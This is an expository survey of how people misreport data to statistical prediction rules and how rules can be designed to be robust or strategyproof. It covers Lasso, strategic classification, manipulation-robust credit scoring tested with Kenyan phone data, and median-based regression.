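The journal version, *Should Humans Lie to Machines?* (Caner and Eliaz, 2024), adds generalized linear models with structured sparsity. In these models, the traits still combine into a weighted sum, but the average outcome can be a curved function of that sum. *A Unified Framework for High-Dimensional Analysis of M-Estimators with Decomposable Regularizers* (2010) gives ordinary regression and logistic regression as special cases of these models. Logistic regression predicts the probability of a yes-or-no event, such as a serious bleed in a patient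 on warfarin.

Under structured sparsity, the penalty takes account of how traits belong together. The group Lasso, for example, keeps or drops whole groups of traits, such as all the answers about a patient's diet. *Group Lasso for generalized linear models in high dimension* (2013) proves that the group Lasso can closely approximate the true model when few groups matter.

The extension makes the result relevant to many more uses, since medical and commercial systems often predict events rather than quantities. But the 2024 abstract still claims truthfulness only in the limit ("in the asymptotic case", where the 2021 abstracts had "in large samples"), and it again requires λ to stay above a threshold. Both 2021 abstracts mention simulations that show how to choose λ in practice, but the 2024 abstract mentions none.

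The shorter argument also carries over. If the predicted probabilities are consistent, the honest error goes to zero, because an error in a probability can't exceed 1. λ needs no lower bound beyond what consistency requires. *Quasi-Likelihood and/or Robust Estimation in High Dimensions* (van de Geer and Müller, 2012) shows that Lasso's accuracy guarantees extend to generalized linear models if the number of real effects is well below √(n / ln p). With 400 people and 500 traits, that figure is about 8, so 20 real effects would be too many.

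The shrinkage that remains can also give users a reason to lie. In logistic regression, a Lasso penalty pulls the predicted probabilities toward the middle, so a patient at high risk tends to get a prediction that is too low. If she can report any number for her traits, she can correct the prediction by overstating the ones that raise her risk.

### Removing the bias afterwards

If shrinkage makes users exaggerate, the statistician could try to undo it after running Lasso. The debiased Lasso does this by adding a correction to the estimates:

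corrected estimates = b + Θ × (average products of the traits with the residuals).

Here Θ is an approximate inverse of the matrix of the traits' variances and covariances. The average products are what Lasso's penalty left unexplained, and the correction adds them back. Each is λ in size for a trait that Lasso kept. Statisticians developed the method to get valid confidence intervals from Lasso. *Generalized Linear Models with Structured Sparsity Estimators* (Caner, 2021) gives a similar correction for generalized linear models.

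In a balanced sample with yes-or-no traits, the corrected estimates are identical to the least-squares estimates. Users therefore have no reason to lie under any prior, but the estimates also have the full variance of least squares, so the statistician gains nothing by using Lasso.

Unlike least squares, the debiased Lasso gives an answer even when traits outnumber people, and it has much less bias than Lasso. But it gives every trait a non-zero estimate with its own noise, and together these estimates add roughly pσ²/n or more to the honest error. In Design 1 with 400 people, that is about 2 for 500 traits and about 21 for 5,000, so the error can grow with the number of traits even when the number of real effects stays the same. Users who can report any number would then want to report zero for the traits they consider irrelevant, which is the lie that Caner and Eliaz wanted a high λ to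 prevent.

Caner and Eliaz say in a footnote that their result extends to the debiased Lasso but needs a different proof, which they don't give. Any such result could also hold only in large samples, since a user who believes that none of the variables matter can still gain by reporting zeros.

Another repair is to let Lasso choose the traits and then re-estimate only those by least squares. This avoids the noise from hundreds of irrelevant traits and removes most of the shrinkage from the ones Lasso keeps. But it doesn't help a user whose prediction is off because of the traits Lasso dropped. In the earlier three-trait example without noise, re-estimating the one trait Lasso keeps gives the same rule as L0, so the patient still gains from lying.

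## Users who want a higher prediction, not an accurate one

Loan applicants want to look creditworthy, people who apply for aid want to look poor, and some act on that wish. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites a study from Indonesia, where a census added a question about flat-screen televisions and people underreported owning one by 16% in a follow-up survey.

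Users who want accurate predictions gain little by lying to an accurate rule, but an applicant with an accurate low score still wants a higher one. Only the effort or expense of lying deters her. She may have to forge a document, pay an adviser or change how she uses her phone. In this section, "lying" includes real changes in behavior that users make only to raise their score.

### A worked example

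Suppose a lender wants to score applicants by their true quality q, which has variance 1 across applicants. Each applicant reports x, which is q plus whatever she adds by lying. Her score is a + bx, where a and b are the intercept and slope of the lender's rule. Unlike the users in earlier sections, she knows the rule.

She values each point of the score at 1, and a lie of size d lowers her payoff by d²/(2g), where g measures how easily she can manipulate her report. Her best lie is d = g × b, so a steeper rule leads everyone who can lie to lie more. Half the applicants can't manipulate their reports (g = 0), and the other half have g = 2. This makes the variance of g equal to 1. An applicant's g is unrelated to her quality, and the lender can't tell which applicants can manipulate their reports.

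An applicant's score differs from her quality by b²g − (1 − b)q + a. The lender sets the intercept so that the scores are right on average, which leaves a mean squared error of

(1 − b)² + b⁴.

The first term is the honest error, which occurs because a slope below 1 gives the reports too little weight, and the second is the error caused by users' lies.

| Rule | Slope | Lie by those who can | Honest error | Actual error |
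|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the report | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Best slope fixed in advance | 0.59 | 1.18 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Best fit to the manipulated data | 0.68 | 1.36 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Best fit to honest data | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The slopes come from an example in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019). The two groups of applicants and the errors were worked out for this report.

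A lender who has only seen honest reports will choose a slope of 1, because it predicts quality perfectly. Once he uses it, half the applicants add 2 to their reports. He can subtract the average lie of 1 from everyone's score, but then honest applicants score 1 too low and the others 1 too high. His error is then as large as if he had ignored the reports.

The lender might respond by refitting the rule to the new data. That gives a slope of 0.5, and applicants then lie less, so the next fit gives 0.8, then 0.61, then 0.73. The slope eventually settles at 0.68, which economists call a fixed point because refitting the rule to the data it produces gives the same rule. The lender then has no reason to change the rule, but it isn't the best one available, since even the slope of 0.5 from the first refit had a slightly smaller error.

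Lying makes the predictions less accurate because applicants exaggerate by different amounts. If everyone had g = 1, everyone facing a slope of 1 would add 1 to her report. The lender could subtract that 1 and predict perfectly, even though every report was false. A rule can therefore predict well without being truthful, and designing a rule for accuracy is quite different from designing one for truthfulness.

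### What it takes to stop the lying

In this example, only a slope of 0 stops the lying. With any positive slope, the benefit of a lie is proportional to its size, while the applicant's loss from lying grows with the square of that size. An applicant who can lie therefore gains by telling a small enough lie.

A curved rule doesn't help. Take two applicants with g = 2 whose qualities are 0 and 1, and suppose there are applicants at every level in between. An applicant who overstates their quality by 0.01 loses 0.000025 by lying, so a truthful rule can't raise the score by more than that over each step of 0.01. Over the 100 steps from 0 to 1, the score can rise by at most 0.0025. This limit shrinks toward zero as the steps get smaller, so the score can't rise at all, and an exactly truthful rule has to ignore the report.

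Settling for approximate truthfulness doesn't help much either. An applicant with g = 2 gains b² from her best lie. To keep that gain to 0.01, the lender has to use a slope of 0.1, which gives him an error of 0.81 and loses most of the information.

Now suppose each unit of lying costs at least a fixed amount c, perhaps because each extra dollar of claimed income needs another forged payslip. A slope b of at most c then gives nobody a reason to lie, because each unit adds only b to the score. If a lie of size d costs c × d plus the d²/(2g) from before, then at slopes above c an applicant lies by g × (b − c), and the lender's error is (1 − b)² + b²(b − c)².

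| Minimum cost per unit, c | Steepest truthful slope | Its error | Best slope | Its error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.82 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If c is at least 1, the lender can have honest reports and perfect predictions. If c is below 1, the most accurate rule always allows some lying, because a rule slightly steeper than the steepest truthful one makes noticeably better use of the reports, while the lies it provokes are tiny and affect the squared error even less.

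A fixed penalty for lying, whatever the size of the lie, can keep an applicant honest. The distaste for false statements that Brown and colleagues found in their experiment may be partly of this kind. An applicant with g = 2 gains b² from her best lie, so an extra penalty of 0.35 for any lie keeps her honest at a slope of 0.59. The lender's error is then 0.17 instead of 0.29.

### Committing to use less of the data

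The slope of 0.59 beats the fixed point only if the lender can stick to it. Once the reports are in, he will find that they should get more weight. A slope of 0.74 fits them best, and switching to it would cut his error from 0.29 to 0.26. But applicants who expect him to switch will lie more, and he will end up back at the fixed point, a slope of 0.68.

Frankel and Kartik prove that this holds for any fixed point with a positive slope. They split the error into the information lost because lies have blurred the reports and the error from not making the best use of what remains. At a fixed point the second part is zero, its minimum, so a slightly flatter rule barely increases it. But a flatter rule immediately reduces lying, and so reduces the first part. In the example, lowering the slope from 0.68 to 0.59 cuts the information loss from 0.32 to 0.26 and adds only 0.03 to the second part.

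The improvement is modest here. If ease of manipulation is unrelated to quality, as in the example, the best slope is always between 79% and 100% of the fixed point, and it approaches 79% as manipulation becomes a bigger problem. Most of the benefit comes from moving away from a slope of 1, which refitting also does.

Commitment can matter far more if the people with the lowest quality are the best at manipulation, as when sellers of poor products buy fake reviews. Frankel and Kartik show that in an extreme case the fixed point does hardly better than ignoring the data, while the best rule is almost perfect. Low-quality users raise their reports by more than high-quality users do, which halves the gaps between them, so the best rule restores the gaps with a slope of about 2. The advice to flatten the rule therefore means choosing a slope below the fixed point's, which isn't always below the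 slope that fits honest data.

The proof assumes that the rule is linear and that users lie in proportion to its slope. It also assumes that lying is pure waste, so a student who prepares for a test learns nothing useful. Finally, it assumes that the statistician cares only about accuracy, not about what users spend on lying. If he cared about that too, he would want an even flatter rule.

The advice reverses if skill at manipulation is valuable enough. A college might think that a student who can prepare well for a test will also do well in her courses. With the numbers in the example, the college should use a rule *steeper* than the fixed point if it gives this skill more than about 38% of the weight and ability the rest.

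Competition makes it hard for a bank to commit to underusing credit data. If many banks use the same data, one bank's rule has little effect on how much applicants manipulate it, so a bank that underuses the data only puts itself at a disadvantage. Frankel and Kartik therefore expect competitive markets to end up at the fixed point. A regulator, or banks acting together, could do better.

*Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2025) studies a way to get some of the benefit of commitment without asking the lender to commit. A separate agency combines several features of the applicant into one score, and the lender sees only the score. The agency can commit to its formula, but the lender will use the score however suits him best. If the agency halved every weight, he would double the score and nothing would change. The best formula therefore underweights some features to discourage distortion and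 overweights others so that the score is still right on average. The lender prefers this to seeing all the features, because he would be tempted to overreact to them.

Frankel and Kartik use credit scores as an example. If applicants can't easily change the length of their credit history but can easily change how much of their credit limit they are using, the score should rely more on the length of their history than it would with the weights that best fit the data. But some loss of information is hard to avoid. In an online appendix, Ball shows that if users' ability to distort varies independently enough across the features, no equilibrium reveals everything about the users, even with nonlinear rules.

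### Yes-or-no decisions

Many prediction rules are used to accept or reject users, who may alter their data to be accepted. Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification, after *Strategic Classification* (2015) by Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues.

Suppose a college wants to admit students whose true test score is at least 60. Coaching can raise a student's score without teaching them anything else. It costs 1 per point, and a place is worth 10 to the student. If the pass mark is 60, everyone with a true score between 50 and 60 gets coaching and gets in. But if the college moves the pass mark to 70, only students with a true score of at least 60 are willing to pay for whatever coaching they need. The college then makes every decision correctly, although all the students with true scores between 60 and 70 have inflated scores.

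Any pass mark gives some students a reason to buy coaching, because a student just below it could gain a place worth 10 with very little coaching. The college could instead admit students by lottery, with the chance of admission rising by 10 percentage points per point scored, from 0 at 55 to 100% at 65. Another point of coaching then adds 1 to a student's expected benefit and costs 1, so she has no reason to buy it. But a student with a true score of 58 has a 30% chance of getting in. If a fifth of the students are spread evenly between 55 and 65, the college gets 5% of its decisions wrong.

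Students may still prefer the lottery, since nobody pays for coaching under it. With the pass mark of 70, students between 60 and 70 pay 5 on average for places they would have had if everyone had been honest.

The higher pass mark works because every student can raise her score at the same cost. Hardt and colleagues prove a more general result for costs they call separable, where changing one's data from x to y costs c₂(y) − c₁(x), or nothing if that is negative. A user can get accepted if the lowest-cost acceptable y is within her reach, which depends only on c₁(x). So any classifier, however complicated, ends up accepting everyone whose c₁(x) is above some cut-off. As *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* (2024) explains, this makes the learning problem one-dimensional. The statistician only needs enough data to find a good cut-off, and Hardt and colleagues give an efficient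 algorithm that gets close to the best possible accuracy against users who manipulate their data.

That best accuracy can be well below what honest data would allow, and it is harder to reach when costs aren't separable. For general costs, even finding a nearly optimal classifier is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. If half of the students in the example couldn't get coaching, the pass mark of 70 would reject any of them whose true scores were between 60 and 70.

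*Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) measures the effect of manipulation on a spam filter. The filter classified 81% of examples correctly with honest data, but only about 54% with manipulated data, barely above the 50% from guessing. A method that anticipated manipulation without preventing it brought accuracy back to about 80% once changing the data was costly enough. However, the manipulation was simulated, and the method was given the true cost of every change.

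### Users who can only hide things

*Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* studies the case where users can leave out information but can't make it up. In that case, requiring truthfulness reduces accuracy no further than users' ability to withhold information already does.

Suppose that 60 of every 100 loan applicants have a good credit record, and all of them would repay. Another 20 have no record, and 15 of those would repay. The last 20 have a bad record, and 4 of those would repay. If nobody could hide a record, the lender would reject only the applicants with bad records and make 9 mistakes. But applicants with bad records can hide them and appear to have none. If the lender still accepts applicants with no record, he ends up accepting everyone and makes 21 mistakes. He does better to accept only applicants with good records, because he then makes 19 mistakes.

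This last rule is truthful, because showing a record never hurts. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (2020) shows that the statistician can turn any classifier into a truthful one. The new classifier gives each user who reports everything the best result she could have obtained from the original by choosing what to hide, so she can't improve her result by hiding data.

This argument is a version of the revelation principle from economics, and it works because hiding is transitive. If a user can hide one fact, and a user without that fact can hide another, the first user could have hidden both from the start. Costly lies don't combine this way. If the cost grows with the square of the lie, two lies of size 1 together cost half as much as one lie of size 2. So if the lender in the first example added each applicant's best lie to her report, the applicant would still gain by adding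 a further lie of her own.

Requiring truthfulness can also reduce the amount of data that the statistician needs. Suppose a user has between 0 and 10 certificates and can show fewer than she has, but not more. A rule that accepts or rejects users based on how many certificates they show can take 2,048 forms, but only 12 are truthful. Eleven of these accept everyone with at least a given number of certificates, and one accepts nobody. Standard guarantees for learning from data require a sample that grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate rules, plus an amount that depends on how confident the statistician wants to be. The natural logarithm falls from 7.6 to 2.5, so the part of the sample that depends on the number of rules shrinks by about two-thirds.

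Zhang and Conitzer study this question more generally. According to *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025), they show that choosing the classifier with the fewest errors on past data can fail even in simple cases once users manipulate. They propose one method that accounts for the manipulation and another that considers only truthful classifiers, and they analyze how much data each needs.

### A field experiment with phone data

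Lenders in Kenya base decisions about small loans on how people use their phones, and borrowers have learned to respond. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) retell a news story about a man who spent several months using 30 SIM cards to study one lender's decisions, then took $30,000 in one day and vanished.

Researchers tested whether a rule designed to account for manipulation predicts better when used on real people. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, who installed an app that recorded their calls, texts and other phone use. Regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid people according to what it predicted about them. For example, a participant might earn up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app predicted that she had a high income.

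To design such a rule, the researchers needed to know how easily people could change each behavior. They began with weeks in which pay didn't depend on phone use, to see how each person normally behaved. In other weeks they paid for a single behavior at a randomly chosen rate, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call. They used the model from the worked example, with a quadratic cost for each behavior, so they could calculate the cost from how people responded to a given payment.

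People sent about 25 more texts a week when paid an extra cent per text, but an extra cent for each person they called during working hours raised the number of people they called by only 0.5. Outgoing calls were easier to manipulate than incoming ones, and the average length of a call was almost impossible to change. Manipulation was also twice as easy for someone at the 90th percentile of ability as for someone at the 10th, and differences of this kind cause the harm in the worked example.

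Users' responses were roughly proportional to the payments, as quadratic costs imply. If each text or call had carried a large minimum cost, small payments would have had no effect. The proportional responses suggest that a fully truthful rule would have had to ignore most phone use.

The researchers then compared two kinds of rules, each using at most three behaviors. One was an ordinary Lasso rule, fitted to data from the weeks without incentives. The other, which they call strategy-robust, minimized the expected error after people had responded to the rule. For income, the Lasso rule subtracted 0.40 cents for every text sent and added 0.63 cents for every call made. The robust rule subtracted only 0.11 cents per text but still added 0.54 cents per call. It also replaced incoming texts with evening texts, which were slightly harder to manipulate.

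Some participants saw only which characteristic the app was predicting. Others also saw the formula and could use a calculator to work out what they would earn. The table gives the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) in dollars, across all the characteristics the app predicted.

| | Lasso rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| No incentives | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Incentives, formula secret | 3.78 | 3.71 |
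| Incentives, formula disclosed | 4.64 | 4.13 |

Without manipulation, the robust rule's squared error is about 4% higher than the Lasso rule's. When the formula is disclosed, the robust rule's squared error is 21% lower than the Lasso rule's. Disclosing the formula raised the Lasso rule's typical error by 23%. A lender who switched from an undisclosed Lasso rule to a disclosed robust rule would see typical error rise by only 9%.

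Keeping the formula secret worked fairly well over these few weeks. People who didn't know it often changed their behavior in the wrong direction, for example by sending more texts to look rich when the rule deducted money for texts. But secrecy only helps until someone works out the formula.

The manipulation was also milder than the model predicted. The disclosed Lasso rule had a typical error of $4.64, not the $7.78 the researchers expected, so most of the robust rule's expected advantage didn't appear. For income alone, the two rules had typical errors of $3.68 and $3.48 with the formula disclosed, each with a standard error of nearly $0.20, so the difference could be chance.

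Phone use was also a weak predictor of income. A regression on ten measures of phone use explained only 2.6% of the variation. By a rough calculation, paying everyone the same amount would have raised the typical error without incentives from $3.57 to about $3.62. Nobody can manipulate a flat payment, so it would probably have done about as well as the disclosed Lasso rule. With a predictor this weak, making a rule exactly truthful sacrifices almost no accuracy, because the predictor adds so little to begin with.

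Björkegren and colleagues compare their method with ordinary least squares only in simulations, where manipulation does far more harm. In one of them, the best predictor is also the easiest to manipulate, and manipulation is ten times easier for half the people than for the rest. Least squares has a squared error of 0.25 on honest data and about 4,200 after people respond. Refitting makes the error swing between about 1,500 and 4,200, whereas in the worked example it settled down. Their robust rule has an error of 6.9. Ignoring all the data would give an error of about 10 (calculated here from the simulation's settings). The error of least squares after people respond is some 400 times that, while the robust rule's is about a third lower.

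A Lasso penalty is no substitute for measuring how hard each predictor is to manipulate. In another simulation, with one predictor that is strong but easy to manipulate and another that is weaker but harder to manipulate, Lasso drops the weaker one first. It shrinks the rule, as Frankel and Kartik recommend, but it should shrink the weight on the easily manipulated predictor instead.

Few lenders could run a months-long experiment to measure these costs, so in the 2020 version of the paper, Björkegren and colleagues also asked 177 people, from academics to online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the payments. The respondents thought manipulation would be easier than it was, but the costs implied by their answers had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured ones. In the 2026 online appendix, the researchers built rules from survey answers instead of measured costs. According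 to their model, the survey-based income rule would improve on Lasso by about four-fifths as much as the rule based on measured costs. For a rule that guesses intelligence, using the survey brought no improvement.

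## Users whose reports are the training data

Here the users supply the data on which the statistician estimates the rule, whereas until now that data came from other people. The statistician already knows each user's traits, but only the user knows her outcome, such as the room temperature she likes best. She wants her fitted value, the rule's prediction for her own traits, to be close to that outcome. The statistician wants a rule that fits the whole group, and he doesn't pay anyone for honesty.

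This creates a conflict even without noise or penalties, because a simple rule can't fit everyone exactly and each user wants it to fit her. Researchers therefore look for strategyproof rules, under which each user does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others report. Many of the rules below are also group strategyproof, meaning that no coalition can lie in a way that helps one member without hurting another.

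### Five people and a thermostat

In the simplest case, the rule uses no traits and gives everyone the same number. *Truthful Univariate Estimators* (Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah, 2016) uses the example of a building with one temperature for all its occupants. Suppose there are five occupants, who like 17, 18, 19, 25 and 26 degrees, so the mean is 21. If the manager sets the temperature to the mean of the reports, the person who likes 19 can report 9, which brings the mean to 19.

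If he uses the median, the temperature is 19. The person who likes 25 would prefer it warmer, but any report above 19 leaves the median where it is, and a report below 19 lowers it. The same goes for everyone else, so nobody can gain by lying. This requires very little of people's preferences. They only have to be single-peaked, meaning that a user likes the estimate less the further it moves from her own value in either direction. (With an even number of reports, the manager must always take the lower of the two middle ones or always the higher. If he averaged them, the people who gave them could pull the result.)

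With normally distributed values, the median loses little accuracy compared with the mean. The mean of n honest reports has a squared error of σ²/n, and the median's is about π/2, or 1.57, times as large. A median of 100 reports is therefore about as accurate as a mean of 64. If the values instead follow a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, the median has half the mean's squared error in large samples.

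### Adding fixed reports

Rules other than the median can also be strategyproof. For example, the manager can add some artificial reports, fixed in advance, and take the median of the whole collection. If he adds 18, 20, 22 and 24, the nine numbers are 17, 18, 18, 19, 20, 22, 24, 25 and 26, and the median is 20. People still have no reason to lie, because the artificial reports act like reports from four more people who never change their answers.

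Economists call such a rule a generalized median and the artificial reports phantoms. Moulin proved in 1980 that every strategyproof rule meeting two mild conditions is a generalized median with one phantom fewer than there are users. The rule must treat all users alike and always return a number between the lowest and highest reports. The ordinary median has half of its phantoms far below every report and half far above. Putting all the phantoms far below gives the lowest report.

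The statistician can therefore find the best truthful estimator just by deciding where to put the phantoms. Caragiannis and colleagues found that if the number of users is even and the population is symmetric, an estimator with one phantom at any finite number and the rest split between the two extremes is at least as accurate as the median, and can be more accurate.

To see why, suppose the population mean is above the phantom, α. The new rule differs from the lower of the two middle reports only when that report is below α. It then returns a higher value, but one no higher than α, so it is closer to the mean. By symmetry, the higher middle report is no more accurate than the lower one. The same argument works in reverse if the mean is below α. The gain fades in large samples, where one phantom rarely changes the result.

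### From 1/4 to 1/16

Populations are often lopsided, and then the median can be far from the mean. Suppose we scale the possible values to run from 0 to 1, and half the population is at 0 and half at 1. The mean is 1/2, but the median of any sample is either 0 or 1. Its squared error is (1/2)² = 1/4, and more data doesn't reduce it. On a thermostat that runs from 16 to 26 degrees, the median would be 5 degrees off.

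If the phantoms are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the estimate in a large sample settles at the number x for which the share of users reporting x or less and the share of phantoms at or below x add up to 1. The share of phantoms at or below x is x, so the share of users reporting more than x must also be x. If 30% of users report 1 and the rest report 0, the estimate is 0.3, which is the mean.

This rule can still give an inaccurate estimate when people have values in between. Suppose half the population is at 1/2 and half at 1. The estimate is 1/2, because half the users are above it, but the mean is 3/4, so the squared error is (1/4)² = 1/16. In the thermostat example, if half the people like 21 degrees and half like 26, the rule picks 21, but the mean is 23.5.

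The estimate is never more than 1/4 away from the mean. If the estimate is x, the mean is highest when the share x of users above the estimate are all at 1 and everyone else is at x. The estimate is then too low by x(1 − x), which is at most 1/4. The same limit holds for estimates that are too high.

No other placement of the phantoms has a better worst case. Let g be the share of phantoms at or below 1/2. If a share g of the population is at 1 and the rest at 1/2, the estimate is 1/2 and the error is g/2. If a share 1 − g is at 0 and the rest at 1/2, the estimate is again 1/2 and the error is (1 − g)/2. One of these errors is at least 1/4, so the worst-case squared error is at least 1/16. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that 1/16 is the best any generalized median can achieve in the limit of large samples. Evenly spaced phantoms achieve it, as do some other placements.

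The mean of honest reports would have a squared error of at most 1/(4n) on this scale, which goes to 0 as n grows. A strategyproof estimator can therefore be inconsistent as well as less accurate at a given sample size. The mean depends on how far each report is above the estimate, but a strategyproof rule has to ignore that distance, since otherwise users would exaggerate.

### What the mean delivers when users lie

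If users respond to incentives, a statistician who averages their reports can't count on getting the mean of honest reports. Hossain and Shah (2020), in *The Effect of Strategic Noise in Linear Regression*, describe what happens instead, a result they credit to Renault and Trannoy. If reports have to stay within a fixed range, the mean has exactly one equilibrium outcome, which equals the outcome that the rule with evenly spaced phantoms gives when users report honestly.

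Suppose the five people's thermostat accepts only reports from 16 to 26. The three who like 17, 18 and 19 all report 16, and the other two report 26. The mean of these reports is 20, which is also what the manager got by adding the values 18, 20, 22 and 24 to the list of honest reports. Nobody can do better by changing their report, because everyone who wants it colder already reports the minimum and everyone who wants it warmer already reports the maximum.

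So if users would end up in this equilibrium, replacing the mean with the evenly spaced phantoms doesn't reduce accuracy. It also gives the statistician honest data, which he can use for other purposes.

Whether this rule is better than the median depends on how one measures error. Suppose 99 of 100 users are at 1 and the last is at 0.99. The evenly spaced phantoms give 0.99, so the squared errors add up to 0.0099. The mean of the honest values would give a total of 0.000099, a hundred times less. Hossain and Shah show that this ratio can grow in proportion to the number of users, whereas the median's total is never more than twice the mean's. But in this example, the rule leaves 99 people off by just 0.01. In the population split between 0 and 1, the median leaves half of the people off by the full range, yet its ratio is only 2 because the mean leaves everyone off by half the range.

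### Why absolute error resists lies

The mean minimizes the sum of squared errors, and the median minimizes the sum of absolute errors. This difference also matters in regression, where the fitted value varies with users' traits.

Under squared error, a report pulls on the rule in proportion to its distance from the fitted value, so a user can pull harder by exaggerating. Under absolute error, every report pulls with the same force, in a direction that depends only on which side of the fitted value it lies. Suppose a user's true outcome is above her fitted value and she reports something even higher. This adds the same constant to the total error of every rule close to the current one, so the current rule is still the best of them. Because the total error is a convex function of the coefficients, the current rule is also the best overall, and her lie doesn't change it. If she instead reports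 something below her fitted value, she pulls that value away from her true outcome.

Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia (2010), in *Incentive compatible regression learning*, prove that minimizing absolute error is group strategyproof when each user holds a single private outcome and wants the fitted value close to it. This means that no group of users can lie together in a way that benefits all of them. The proof covers any convex set of rules, including linear ones, but requires a fixed way of breaking ties. They also show that users can gain by lying under any strictly convex loss whose slope grows without limit, such as squared error, unless the rule can fit everyone exactly.

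Losses that grow more slowly than absolute error can also give users a reason to lie. If the statistician minimizes the sum of the square roots of the errors for users at 1, 2, 4 and 6, he picks 2. If the user at 6 reports 4, he picks 4.

*Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions* (Chen, Podimata and colleagues, 2018) extends the result to weighted absolute errors, as long as the weights don't depend on the reports, and to any convex penalty on the coefficients. Lasso and ridge penalties therefore give users no reason to lie here. In the earlier settings they gave users a reason to lie about their traits, but here the statistician already knows the traits. Phantoms are also penalties, since each one adds a term that grows as the estimate moves away from a fixed number.

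Chen and colleagues also find that in every strategyproof regression, the other users' reports determine the lowest and highest fitted values a user can get. If her report falls between these limits, her fitted value equals it. Otherwise, she gets the nearer limit. An honest user therefore always gets the available value closest to her true one.

With normal noise, minimizing absolute error in regression loses about as much accuracy as using the median instead of the mean to estimate a single number. By a standard result in statistics, the variance of the estimated coefficients in large samples is 1.57 times that of least squares. When users report honestly, the part of the error that comes from estimating the coefficients is therefore 57% larger.

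### Lines through the middle of two groups

Other rules besides minimizing absolute error can fit a line without giving users a reason to lie. In 2004, Perote and Perote-Peña proposed a family of such rules for users who have one public trait and one private outcome, and who want the line to pass close to their own outcome. The statistician uses the traits to choose two groups of users. For each user in one group, he finds the median direction toward the users in the other. He then takes the median of these directions and draws the line through the two users that direction connects.

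They claimed that such a rule is strategyproof if the groups have no members in common or if one contains the other. Chen and colleagues found a mistake in the proof and a counterexample for each case. In one counterexample, the first group has traits 1, 3 and 5 and outcomes 0, 1 and 1.9, while the second has traits 0, 2 and 4 and outcomes 1, 2 and 3. If everyone is honest, the line is flat at 1, so the user with trait 4 wants 3 but gets 1. If she reports 1.8 instead, the line changes and predicts 1.8 for her.

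The claim holds under stricter conditions, and the rules are then group strategyproof. Any one of three conditions is enough: the two groups are identical, everyone in one has a lower trait than everyone in the other, or the groups share no members and one has a single member. In the second case, the rule is what statisticians already knew as the resistant line, which makes the median gap between outcome and line zero in each group.

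To prove this for the resistant line, suppose some users lie and the line changes. Two different lines cross at most once, so in at least one of the groups the line moved in the same direction for everybody. Say it moved up. At least half of that group had outcomes on or below the old line. If those users had all been honest, their reports would now be strictly below the new line, and the median gap couldn't be zero. So at least one of them lied, and the line moved further from her true outcome.

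Chen and colleagues generalize this to any number of traits, with one group of users for each coefficient, including the intercept. A flat boundary must be able to separate any of the groups from the rest. With two or more traits, they don't know whether the statistician can always find such groups that each contain a reasonable share of the users.

Huang and colleagues cite a 2015 laboratory study in which Perote, Perote-Peña and Vorsatz found more misreporting under least squares than under a resistant line.

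Chen and colleagues also give an example of a rule that is strategyproof but not group strategyproof. With two users, the statistician can set each user's fitted value to the outcome the other reports. Neither can affect her own fitted value, so neither gains by lying alone. But if each reports the other's outcome, both get the fitted values they want.

### Users who hold several values

A user may have more than one private outcome, as when a store manager reports the expected demand for many products. Dekel and colleagues assume that such a user wants the smallest average absolute error over all her outcomes. Minimizing absolute error is then not strategyproof, even when the statistician chooses only a single number. Suppose one user has outcomes 1, 1 and 0, another has 0, 0 and 1, and the statistician breaks ties in favor of 0. He picks 0, and the first user's average error is 2/3. If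 she reports 1, 1 and 1, he picks 1 and her average error falls to 1/3.

Dekel and colleagues propose that the statistician change each user's values for her, as this lie would. He finds the rule, of the kind he is using, that best fits her values and replaces them with that rule's predictions. He then minimizes absolute error on the new data. In the example, he replaces the first user's values with 1, 1 and 1 and the second's with 0, 0 and 0. Dekel and colleagues prove that this method is group strategyproof when the rule is a single number or a line through the origin.

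The method can triple the total absolute error. Suppose just over half the users have just over half of their values at 1, and all other values are 0. The method changes all of those users' values to 1 and picks 1, although only about a quarter of the original values are 1. The error is about three times what it would be at 0. Dekel and colleagues prove that no strategyproof rule without payments can guarantee an error less than three times the minimum.

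Under this method, users can gain by lying when the fitted line has an intercept. In one example, a user whose true values are 1 and 0 reduces her average error from 5/8 to 1/2 by reporting 1 and 1. Dekel and colleagues conjecture that with two or more coefficients and at least three values per user, a strategyproof rule that can produce every possible fit must always choose the fit that one particular user prefers. Such a rule's total error can be arbitrarily many times the minimum. If the conjecture is right, the good results for regression depend on each user having only one value at stake.

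### The worst case in regression

When each user has one outcome, researchers have measured the accuracy of a strategyproof rule by the ratio of its total squared error to that of least squares on honest data. Chen and colleagues proved that no strategyproof rule can guarantee a ratio below 2. The best guarantee they had was for minimizing absolute error, which keeps the ratio to at most n, the number of users. They asked whether any strategyproof rule has a better guarantee.

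Huang and colleagues answered this in September 2026 with the d + 1 mentioned near the start, where d is the number of coefficients. They minimize absolute error but give some users more weight. An example with one coefficient shows why this helps. Suppose a chain ships an item to its stores in proportion to their floor area. Eleven small stores each have area 1 and need none of it, and one large store has area 10 and needs 10. The statistician has to choose how much to ship per unit of area.

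| Method | Shipped per unit of area | Large store gets | Each small store gets | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, honest reports | 0.90 | 9.0 | 0.90 | 9.9 |
| Absolute error, equal weights | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Absolute error, weighted | 1 | 10 | 1 | 11 |

With equal weights, the eleven small stores just outweigh the large store, which gets nothing. A user's leverage is how far her own fitted value would move under least squares if her report rose by 1. Huang and colleagues weight each user by the square root of her leverage, which here gives the large store ten times the weight of a small one. The weights depend only on floor area, which the statistician knows, so the rule is still group strategyproof.

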